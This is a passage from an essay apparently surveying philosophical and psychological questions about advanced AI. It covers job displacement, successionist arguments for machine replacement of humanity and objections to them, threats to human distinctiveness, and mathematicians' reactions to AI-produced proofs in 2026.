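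None of this can settle what will happen in the long run, because today's systems do only some of a worker's tasks, while Barnett's argument is about machines that can do all of them. The history of horses in America shows the risk of extrapolating. Their numbers were higher at the end of the nineteenth century than before the railways, because horses still carried people and goods to and from the station, and fell only after engines could do that as well. Both Noah Smith and Barnett would therefore expect a flat employment rate in 2026.

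Optimists and pessimists sometimes disagree less than they seem to. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast guests' arguments about AI and judged that only 37 per cent of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about jobs contradicted each other, compared with 82 per cent of the pairs about existential risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people, whether the labour market will recover without government help, and whether the change is worth the instability. Better employment figures could help with the first two disagreements but not with the third.

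### The case for successors

People who had lost their work and influence would still be alive. Some writers go further and argue that replacing humanity altogether with machines would be acceptable, or even good. This view is called successionism, and most of its defenders welcome the prospect.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the most attractive picture of being superseded in *Mind Children* (1988). He foresaw a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and thought we should regard these machines as our children. Parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better. On this view, the machines' lack of human genes hardly matters, because they will carry on our knowledge and culture. The comparison works better now than in 1988, because today's AI systems learn from a large part of what humans have written.

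Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, urged an audience in 2023 to prepare for succession to AI and not to resist it. He has since argued that succession is more or less inevitable because humanity has no single government that could prevent it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time acquire the most resources and power. The last step assumes much of what is disputed in the debate about takeover. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that succession will happen, not that we should hasten it.

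The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do it with fairly little sacrifice. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we like, and so give them much better lives than ours. They might never be ill, bored, or cruel to one another. Because humans would compete with them for the planet's resources, Shiller concludes that we should "engineer our extinction" and leave the resources to them.

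Shiller's proposal need not involve killing anyone, because people could bring about extinction by having no more children. It also follows from an idea that many people accept in milder forms, that we should make sacrifices so that those who come after us can live better. If humanity had to die out, most of us would probably prefer that happy and curious machines survived it. But to show that we should choose extinction, Shiller needs a future with only the machines to be better than one with humans in it, not just better than one with neither.

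### Objections to replacement

The successors might not be conscious, since intelligence may be possible without experience. In that case there would be nobody to enjoy the better lives. Nick Bostrom described such a future in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a "Disneyland without children", full of economic miracles that benefit no one.

Doubt about whether the successors would be conscious doesn't by itself refute Shiller's argument, at least for someone who simply multiplies values by probabilities. If their lives would contain ten times as much happiness as ours, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they would be conscious, replacing humanity has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 1 for keeping it. But replacement would be irreversible, and waiting might improve the odds. A few centuries spent finding out whether machines can feel anything would be a short delay in a future that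 could last for millions of years.

Shiller also seems to overlook the less drastic option of creating the new beings and keeping the humans. The two would compete for resources if they shared a planet, but beings that could live almost anywhere would not have to stay on Earth. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so leaving one to us would deprive the successors of almost nothing. If they were as good as Shiller imagines, they might even like having us around.

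Being superseded would also be a significant loss to living people. Many want children and grandchildren. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do, such as long-term medical research, would seem pointless if everyone knew that humanity would die out with the present generation. Machine successors might take an interest in our mathematics and music, but they would not need a cure for cancer.

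Nobody has agreed to be superseded, either. Parents choose to have children, and their choice doesn't normally stop their neighbours from having children too. A small number of AI researchers who built successors for the whole species would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom have never heard of the question. This objection wouldn't apply if everyone voluntarily chose to stop having children, but nobody expects that to happen.

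Klotz questions whether the successors would last. He argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that leads a species to create threats to its own existence, as humans have done with nuclear weapons. Artificial minds, even well-aligned ones, might have the same problem. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one species that hasn't yet destroyed itself. But anyone who wants to hand the future to machines because they will carry it further should have some reason to think the machines would last.

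### Williams and the charge of speciesism

Successionists reply that many of these objections are prejudiced. According to Elon Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect humanity from AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the word famous in the 1970s, argued that preferring the interests of humans just because they are human is like preferring those of white people because they are white. In his view, moral consideration should depend on whether a being can suffer or enjoy its life. If he is right, discounting a machine's happiness because the machine runs on silicon would be equally arbitrary.

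The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams answered Singer in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that human beings have no special cosmic importance, but pointed out that nothing else does either. We care about humans from our own point of view, which is the only one from which we can care about anything. He also denied that preferring humans works like racism. Racists have usually felt obliged to support "he's one of us" with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason to help someone without such claims.

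Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who come to Earth, study us carefully and conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought the proper question for any humans who were persuaded was "Whose side are you on?" Shiller's proposal is this scenario with machines in place of the aliens.

It is a good question, but people have asked it in support of some very bad causes. Many white Southerners asked it of anyone who supported civil rights. Williams needs a way to tell decent loyalty from vicious loyalty. It isn't quite enough to observe that racists give bad reasons, because a racist who gave no reasons would be no better. Loyalty to family or friends suggests a way to tell the difference. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not set fire to the stranger's house to keep her child warm. Loyalty to humanity might likewise entitle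 us to go on existing and to decline to create our replacements, but not to torture conscious machines or ignore their pain.

Opponents of replacement can also object without relying on Williams. Suppose someone proposed that the Belgians should have no more children, so that happier Danes could have Belgium. A Belgian could object that people who already exist, with plans and families and a country, don't have to give up their place merely because others would enjoy it more. He wouldn't need to claim that Belgians matter more than Danes. The same objection to replacing humanity doesn't depend on species, so it isn't speciesist.

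The charge can be turned against some successionists. If greater intelligence gives machines a better claim to the future than ours, it also gives clever humans a better claim than slow ones, which hardly anyone wants to defend. Shiller is less exposed to this objection because his argument is about how well the successors' lives would go. But he would have to accept that cheerful humans have a better claim than gloomy ones. Someone who rejects that reasoning among humans should also reject it between humans and machines, whichever side it favors. Once conscious machines with plans of their own existed, it would be wrong to get rid of them just to make room for happier people.

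## Whether thinking machines would take away human distinctiveness

The fear of losing our superiority doesn't depend on machines disobeying anyone or taking anyone's job. As an argument against building thinking machines, it goes like this:

1. Humans stand above everything else on Earth because they alone can reason.
2. If people build a thinking machine, humans will no longer be alone in reasoning.
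3. People will then stop believing that they stand above everything else.
4. Losing that belief would harm them.
5. Therefore there is a reason not to build a thinking machine.

The conclusion is modest, because other reasons could outweigh this one. The second premise is nearly true by definition, although someone who thinks reasoning requires consciousness might reject it for some machines. The other premises are much more doubtful.

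### Being alone in reason, or having it

The first premise has a long history. Aristotle thought that reason set humans apart from other animals, and Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. Crows and chimpanzees solve simple problems, so humans are not quite the only animals that reason, but a defender of the premise can say that only humans do it well.

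The main problem with basing human worth on being the only reasoners is that our worth would then depend on whether anyone else can reason, however far away they are. Suppose astronomers picked up signals from an intelligent civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy. We would have to conclude that every human is worth less than we had thought, and that killing one is less serious. The signals would have taken about two and a half million years to reach us, so we would also have to conclude that our species never had this worth. Limiting the claim to Earth avoids the problem, but it is hard to see why distance should matter.

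Immanuel Kant gave a better account in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes price from dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, while a thing with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought that rational beings have dignity because they can set their own ends and act on a moral law. He didn't limit this to humans, and as a young man he had speculated about the inhabitants of other planets. On this view, a second kind of rational being doesn't reduce the dignity of the first, just as the birth of a second child doesn't make the first one matter less. Machines may well lower the price of human thinking, as the economists' arguments about wages suggest, but they don't lower human dignity.

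A thinking machine might not even have what Kant meant by reason, since it could prove theorems without setting any goals of its own. If it did set its own goals and could act on a moral law, it would have dignity too, and we would have to ask what we owed it.

Newborn babies and people with severe dementia cannot reason in this way, which is a well-known problem for Kant's account and one much older than computers. Some Kantians reply that these people belong to a kind of being that normally can reason this way. Other philosophers conclude that human worth must rest on something else.

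### The image of God

Christians have traditionally held that humans have a special worth because God made them in his image. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, calls the gift of intelligence an essential aspect of that image. This sounds close to the first premise, and it might seem to make human dignity depend on what the next AI model can do.

The note avoids this by giving intelligence a broad meaning. It follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. Both belong to the whole person, who has a body, learns from other people, and loves and chooses as well as calculates. In AI research, by contrast, "intelligence" means the ability to produce suitable results, however the system produces them. The note therefore credits AI with sophisticated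 abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". It criticises Turing's test for measuring only the performance of intellectual tasks and leaving out the rest of human experience.

Part of this case is risky because it depends on what machines can't do. The note admits that AI can already surpass people in many fields. It says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. It also says that AI lacks a body, but engineers can supply one of sorts. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, reads the note as insisting on a vast gulf between human intelligence and the most advanced AI, and as trying to calm both hopes and fears about AGI. But a gulf in abilities can narrow, and a believer whose sense of worth depended on it would have reason to worry as AI improved.

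Pope Leo XIV made the point more safely in his first encyclical, which is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In a passage that appears in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), Leo says that human beings always transcend their achievements and "any possible technical simulation" because they are called to a full life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others. "Possible" covers future machines as well as present ones, and no machine could outdo people at a calling, since a calling isn't a contest.

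This will reassure only people who believe in the calling. It doesn't rule out God calling machines too, just as Turing allowed that God could give them souls, but the encyclical's argument doesn't depend on humans being the only ones called.

In a secular version, people matter because they matter to one another. Parents, for example, don't love a child for being cleverer than a machine. This version has trouble explaining why people with no friends or family matter, whereas in Leo's everyone has at least one relationship, with God.

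### Freud's three blows and Mazlish's fourth

In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin that humans descend from animals. The third blow, Freud thought, was his own. Psychoanalysis had shown that much of our mental life is unconscious, so that the ego "is not master in its own house". (Putting oneself third after Copernicus and Darwin suggests that human self-love had survived the first two blows fairly well.)

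The historian Bruce Mazlish added a fourth blow to Freud's three in his 1967 essay "The Fourth Discontinuity". He described each of Freud's blows as ending a supposed break in nature: between the Earth and the heavens, between humans and animals, and between the rational mind and its irrational depths. The remaining break was between humans and machines. Mazlish argued that it was no more real than the others, since humans evolved along with their tools, and that people would go on distrusting technology until they stopped believing in the break.

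The comparison is comforting because people still valued one another after the earlier blows. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, nearly ninety years after *On the Origin of Species*, ascribes equal dignity to all human beings. It describes them as "endowed with reason and conscience" but doesn't claim that only humans are.

Freud simplified the history. Dennis Danielson, a historian of ideas, has argued that in the medieval picture of the universe the centre was the lowest place, not the best, so Copernicus in a sense promoted the Earth by putting it among the planets. People may have come to see this as a humiliation only later.

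A bigger difference is that Copernicus and Darwin discovered existing facts, while somebody has to build a thinking machine. The Earth would have gone round the Sun even if the Church had silenced Copernicus, but humans will remain the best reasoners on Earth if nobody builds a thinking machine. Someone who opposes building one is therefore unlike the professors who supposedly refused to look through Galileo's telescope at what was already there.

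That defence doesn't help people who take pride in the idea that no mere mechanism could reason. If thinking machines are possible, these people are already mistaken, and not building the machines would only keep them from finding out.

Thinking machines might also hurt human pride more than the earlier blows from astronomy and biology did. People can easily forget about Copernicus at work, but someone whose machine writes better reports than they do is reminded of it every day. Astronomy and biology also left people able to take pride in their reason, since the discoveries took a good deal of it, whereas thinking machines threaten that source of pride too.

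### Whether losing the belief would be a harm

Losing a flattering belief can hurt, even when the belief was false, but that pain is often a poor reason to protect it. An eighteenth-century aristocrat might have suffered terribly on learning that his blood was no better than his coachman's. Hardly anyone would think that a reason not to tell him, partly because the belief had helped him to treat the coachman badly. People have similarly used the belief in human superiority to excuse how they treat animals.

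If humans are distinctive only until someone builds a thinking machine, their position is like that of an only child who is about to have a sister. He may mind very much when she arrives, and his parents should be kind about it, but few people would think that a reason not to have her.

More seriously, people might infer that if humans aren't special, human lives don't matter, and then despair or treat one another worse. If Kant or Leo is right, that inference would be mistaken, but it could still do harm. Whether people actually react this way is a question for psychologists.

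### Robots that look too human

Psychologists who study social identity have found that people like their own group to be distinct from others. They feel uncomfortable when the line between groups blurs, a reaction called distinctiveness threat. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), tested whether robots also cause this discomfort. They showed people photographs of three kinds of robot: mechanical ones such as a wheeled vehicle, humanoids with roughly human-shaped bodies, and androids built as copies of real people.

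In the first study, each of 182 Italian participants saw one robot. In the second, 51 students at the University of Trento, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds. Participants rated their agreement with four statements about damage to humans, for example that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence". Participants in the second study also rated whether the robots blurred the boundary between humans and machines. All ratings were on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

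| Kind of robot | Damage to humans, first study | Damage to humans, second study | Blurred boundary, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 2.19 | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Humanoid | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
| Android | 3.23 | 4.16 | 4.47 |

In the first study, the difference in perceived damage between androids and mechanical robots was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call fairly large. But even people who had looked at an android mostly disagreed that it would damage humanity, with an average rating of 3.23. In the second study, people who had looked at an android were roughly neutral.

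Ferrari and colleagues also found that how human the robot looked statistically explained the difference, while how much mind or human character people saw in it did not. In the second study, the sense of a blurred boundary explained part of the difference. The researchers compare androids to impostors, people who pass as members of a group they don't belong to and whom its members tend to resent.

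This fits the distinctiveness hypothesis, but it gives little support to an argument about reason. The participants worried about the robot that looked like a person, whether or not they thought it had a mind. The measure also mixes the fear for human identity with other fears, since one of its four statements was that the robot would soon control humans and another was that people could easily use it for evil. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge this, though they report a similar pattern for each statement. Other researchers have since replicated the main result.

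### Robots that can disobey

Robots can alarm people by seeming autonomous as well as by looking human. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to human identity and to jobs, resources and safety. They were also more opposed to robotics research.

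That last result is the most relevant of these psychological findings to the case against building thinking machines. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the opposition to research and the more negative attitudes towards robots, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often more important. So at least some of the people who would stop the research seem to be more worried about being supplanted or harmed than about losing human distinctiveness. *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), a laboratory study of 125 people, also linked aversion to autonomous technology to concerns about both control and human uniqueness. This link is a correlation, so it can't show that either concern causes the aversion.

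### Redefining what is human

When the Go program AlphaGo began to beat the best human players, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people started talking about what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments that followed. Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes that humans share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that they thought distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second list.

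About 800 other people then read an article, half of them about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable features of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. They found it again in later experiments, including one that only told people AI was improving. Their published work covers five studies with 5,111 participants.

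An experiment with about 400 people in each group can reliably detect a shift as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. The result is therefore good evidence that opinions move in this direction, but a statistically significant difference could still be small.

Santoro and Monin had also expected readers to play down the attributes that AI shares, but people who read that machines were becoming good at logic thought logic just as essential to being human. This is roughly what Kant would have advised. Apparently most people don't think an ability has to be ours alone to be an important part of us, which counts against the first premise of the argument.

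The AI Effect sometimes involves changing the standard for what is distinctively human after machines have met it. Ferrari and colleagues mention the suggestion that people stopped thinking of chess as a typically human skill once machines could play it. *Antiqua et Nova* says that true intelligence involves a body and love, and it says so just as machines are getting good at other things. But the Church can hardly have invented this broad idea of intelligence in response to AI, since it draws on Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century.

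The shift isn't obviously harmful either. Monin suggests that employers may come to value interpersonal skills more, and Simmons asks whether teachers and carers might then get more respect and money. A society that admired kindness more relative to skill at computation might even be an improvement.

The worry is that people may run out of attributes to call distinctively human. Language models now make jokes, and many users think that they have personalities, although humour and personality were both on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human attributes. People can still say that a machine only imitates humour or love and feels nothing. That may be true, but it makes human distinctiveness depend on consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for in a machine.

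### How people treat one another

Thinking machines might bring people together by giving them a common rival. Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray tested this idea in "Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?" (2020), which reports six studies with 3,312 people. Prompting people to think about robot workers reduced their prejudice against other races and religions. In an economic simulation, it also led participants to pay members of their own and other groups more equally. Thinking about robots seemed to make people see all humans as one group and the differences between them as less important.

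Research by Adam Waytz and others points the other way. Esade's *The invisible shift* reports that people who feared automation were more likely to support punitive immigration policies. People asked to imagine a robot taking their job became more likely to say that immigrants should be the first to lose work. Perhaps robots in general remind people of what they have in common, while the prospect of losing their own job to one makes them want someone else to lose work first. That would reconcile the results, but it is a guess, and it concerns the fear for jobs as much as the fear for human distinctiveness.

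A more troubling possibility is that seeing machines as humanlike leads people to think of one another as more like machines. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which some participants read about EmpathicMind, a fictitious AI with emotional skills. Others read about InsightMind, which was highly intelligent but had no emotional skills, and a control group read about a simple program for analysing surveys. Only those who read about EmpathicMind became more inclined than the control group to dehumanise other people.

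This is the best evidence of an actual harm, because the people who suffer from dehumanisation aren't mistaken about their own worth. But it is a reason not to build machines that seem to have feelings, rather than a reason not to build machines that think. A company could sell a very capable system without giving it a sympathetic manner, though it might make fewer sales.

### The machine or the belief

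People in these experiments reacted to what they had seen or read about machines, without having to meet one that could think. Some of the programs they read about did not exist. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people judged creative writing more harshly when they believed AI had produced it, and that this bias was very hard to overcome. Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* makes a similar philosophical complaint. It denies that today's systems have any conscious experience, and blames the ideology of "superhuman" AI for the growing devaluation of human agency.

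If that is right, leaving thinking machines unbuilt would not prevent the harm as long as companies kept announcing them. More honest advertising might do more good. But if people did build a machine that outdid them at nearly everything, they would notice however carefully companies worded their advertising, and "superhuman" would be a fair description of its abilities.

It is hard to tell how long any of these effects would last, because the experiments mostly measured opinions soon after people had read an article or looked at pictures, whereas the fear is about decades. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, asks whether people who use AI every day still feel threatened by its advances, and whether they will get used to them. Most of the robot research used pictures or videos, and meeting a robot in person may be less alarming. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study of 24 people who talked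 to an android, in which 45 of their 70 comments included some positive feeling. One expert consulted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center expects the blurring of the line between humans and machines to inspire people to value more deeply what makes them human.

The hurt of losing the belief that only humans can think would probably be temporary, because a child who grows up with thinking machines will never have held that belief. The humiliation Turing predicted would fall mainly on the generations alive when the machines arrived.

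Dehumanisation might not fade in the same way, since each new machine with a warm voice could encourage it again. The discomfort with androids might also return whenever someone mistook one for a person. To address this, Ferrari and colleagues suggest giving androids a visible mark, such as a tattoo or a special style of dress. They doubt that it would be enough, because the mixture of human and mechanical features may itself disturb people.

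## Achievement, skill and purpose when machines do better

Most people care whether they are good at something and whether it is useful to anyone, but few often think about human superiority. A person can do something well, be the best at it, be needed for it, or be valued for it, and can have some of these without the others. For example, a village doctor may not be the best in the country, but she does her job well, the village needs her, and her patients value her.

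Suppose a machine diagnoses illness better than a village doctor. She is as good a doctor as before, and she was never the best, so she hasn't lost that position. But the village may no longer need her diagnoses, and whether it still values her depends on why it valued her before. A better machine always displaces whoever was best at a task, but hardly anyone is the best. It makes someone unnecessary only if other people can use the machine and mainly want the result.

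### Go and chess after the machines

Lee Sedol of South Korea was one of the strongest Go players in history when he lost four games out of five to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. (He had also quarrelled with the Korean Go association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason.)

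Lee suffered a real loss, mainly that he could no longer be the best. Other professionals kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's choice. Players made significantly better moves after AlphaGo's victory. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were better than earlier novel moves had been.

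Some of the improvement may come from memorising the programs' favourite openings, which is less impressive than understanding them. The study measured how well people played, not how much they enjoyed it, so it doesn't contradict Lee.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any grandmaster. People still play chess in large numbers, and Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Programs play one another at a much higher standard than people do, but few people watch. Human players are still needed because spectators want to see what a person will do under pressure, and the rules protect this by treating help from a computer as cheating.

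### Whether mathematics is like chess

Most work differs from chess in that people want the result, whoever produces it. People who need a bridge don't want a human to have worked out the stresses in it for the sake of it. Pure mathematics is somewhere in between. Many mathematicians love the activity for its own sake, but other people also use the theorems they prove. A theorem can also be proved for the first time only once, whereas a chess player can always start another game.

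In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of some of the most famous open problems. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement as written in Lean, so people still have to check that the statement says what they meant.

| Announced result | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, on how far the primes stray from their expected distribution (Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Outsiders have certified the Lean proof, but there is no complete readable version |
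| Navier–Stokes equations, on the flow of fluids (OpenAI, 8 September) | The Lean code doesn't match the written paper, though it probably does contain a solution |
| A separate Navier–Stokes result (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November) | Unverified: no outside check reported, and a numerical certificate it needs not yet released |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, from particle physics (OpenAI, 26 October) | A committee that OpenAI convened accepts the Lean code, but the written proof is unreleased |
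| 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (OpenAI, 6 October) | Largely unverified: only about 300 results formalised, and several papers retracted or amended |

The Riemann proof is the most secure. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files himself, ran a second, independently written checker, and found no errors. The doubts about the others come from news reports. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the Cambridge study that found the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, also in Hindustan Times, mentions the missing certificate. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning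 fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Yang–Mills committee says "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The figures for the 722 manuscripts are from Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*.

### What mathematicians said they had lost

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians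 are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*. If the signatories are right, machines that solve problems have not yet fulfilled the purpose of mathematicians' work, which is understanding.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting a machine's proof may also take many people. That is a fair point about length, but the people who wrote those pages at least understood their own parts.

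Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, declined to sign for a different reason. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that mathematicians lie on a spectrum. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly to solve problems. People of the second kind have lost more. Gowers's group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models now prove theorems without that insight, so the group has lost one of its main motives.

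Gowers also tells a story that supports the declaration. When he was about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes, not knowing that Euler had done so over 200 years earlier. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between those:

- first differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- second differences: 12, 18, 24
- third differences: 6, 6

He found that for *n*th powers the sequence always becomes constant after *n* steps, at *n*! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He never found his proof, but he later understood polynomials much better than he would have otherwise. He didn't know that Euler had got there first, so it didn't reduce his pleasure or what he learned. It might have if he had known, since he was hoping to solve the problem.

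In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who is excited about AI, sorted his colleagues' reactions by the stages of grief. One doctoral student had been stuck on a step that ChatGPT then proved at the first attempt, and wondered what the point was. A postdoctoral researcher was thinking of leaving mathematics. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length a note by Alpöge, who as a student had secretly planned to tackle the Riemann hypothesis decades later. Even he described his success as the loss of "a principal guiding light", though he also called it a dawn for science.

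One response is to find other work that needs mathematicians. In a lecture quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Terence Tao recommended giving less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing proofs. Much of this work remains to be done. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, dated 22 November, still depended on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

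But Rubinstein wrote that guide with the help of three AI systems, and machines that can find such proofs may well learn to explain them too. Explaining proofs may therefore give people a purpose only for a while. Understanding them is a more secure purpose, because nobody can do it for someone else. Even if a machine wrote the perfect textbook, the student would still have to read it and do the exercises.

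### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described a more general version of the problem in "Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap" (2021). Roughly, they think an achievement is greater the more valuable the result, the more the person contributed to it, and the harder it was to produce. When a machine does most of the work, people may get an excellent result that is nobody's achievement. This mirrors the better-known "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody is to blame.

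In October, OpenAI released proofs of open mathematical problems. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, notes in *Slopocalypse* that by OpenAI's account they came from giving a model simple prompts for 4,000 such problems. One proof established a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that if a human had found this proof, "it would be an instant Fields Medal", but the people who typed the prompts did not deserve one for doing so.

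Alpöge, by contrast, chose the approach and led the work to a simpler version of the problem. Then, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Winning jockeys do achieve something, so Alpöge's achievement is smaller but still real.

How much the gap matters depends on what else is at stake. It would be terrible for a researcher to keep a machine away from a cancer problem so that she could have the satisfaction of solving it. The Riemann hypothesis is a better candidate for leaving to humans. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) says he felt as if a mountain outside his window had vanished overnight, but he concedes that the proof won't change many people's lives.

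In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher suggested that people outdone by machines could seek achievement in games and virtual worlds instead. The philosopher Lucas Scripter replied in 2022 that Danaher had overstated the threat outside work. Some activities are worthwhile because of how they change the person who does them, and a machine can't take those over. Learning patience is one example, and coming to understand a proof seems to be another. Scripter is right about this, but his point is little comfort to someone who wanted to cure a disease, because the change they cared about was in the patient.

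### Purpose in a solved world

Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a world where the machines are safe, everyone is rich, and technology is about as good as physics allows. People there have no need to work, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. Much of what they do in their free time also has a practical purpose that technology could serve instead, which he calls deep redundancy. Someone who runs to keep fit could take a drug with the same effect. Someone who enjoys choosing furniture could let a machine choose, and would like its choices better. Even parents might find that a robot was better at caring for their children.

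Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty or knowledge, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Other people and traditions can also give us purposes that no machine can fulfil for us. For example, if a friend wants you to sing at her wedding, sending a better singer wouldn't give her what she wants.

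The wedding singer is the most convincing of these examples, because the singer is needed and not just kept busy. Parents go to school concerts even though they could hear better performances of every piece at home, which suggests that being valued in this way has never depended on skill.

The philosopher Bernard Suits saw that artificial purposes might not satisfy people. In *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and argued that people in utopia would do little else. He then imagined them discovering that their carpentry and science were only games, and concluding that their lives weren't worth living. Thomas Hurka took a more moderate view in "Games and the Good" (2006), arguing that winning a hard game is a real achievement, but that an equally hard success is a better one if it also does some great good.

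Hurka's point suggests that a solved world would lack something, though not that it would be worse than ours. We would not preserve malaria so that doctors could have the better kind of achievement. People also might not take up the games. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed read less, although they had more time and the library had stopped charging them. But these villagers were also poor and anxious, unlike Bostrom's utopians, so the comparison is weak. Many comfortable pensioners fill their days happily, though most of them have already spent part of their lives being needed.

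### Losing skill and interest

So far, the village doctor has kept her skill. If she stops using it because a machine does the work, she may also lose the ability to do that work well. Researchers have begun to measure this loss of skill.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | Nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised maths with a chatbot like ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints, or without AI, by random assignment | The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse than the group without AI in an exam they took unaided. The hints version raised practice scores by 127% and did no clear harm |
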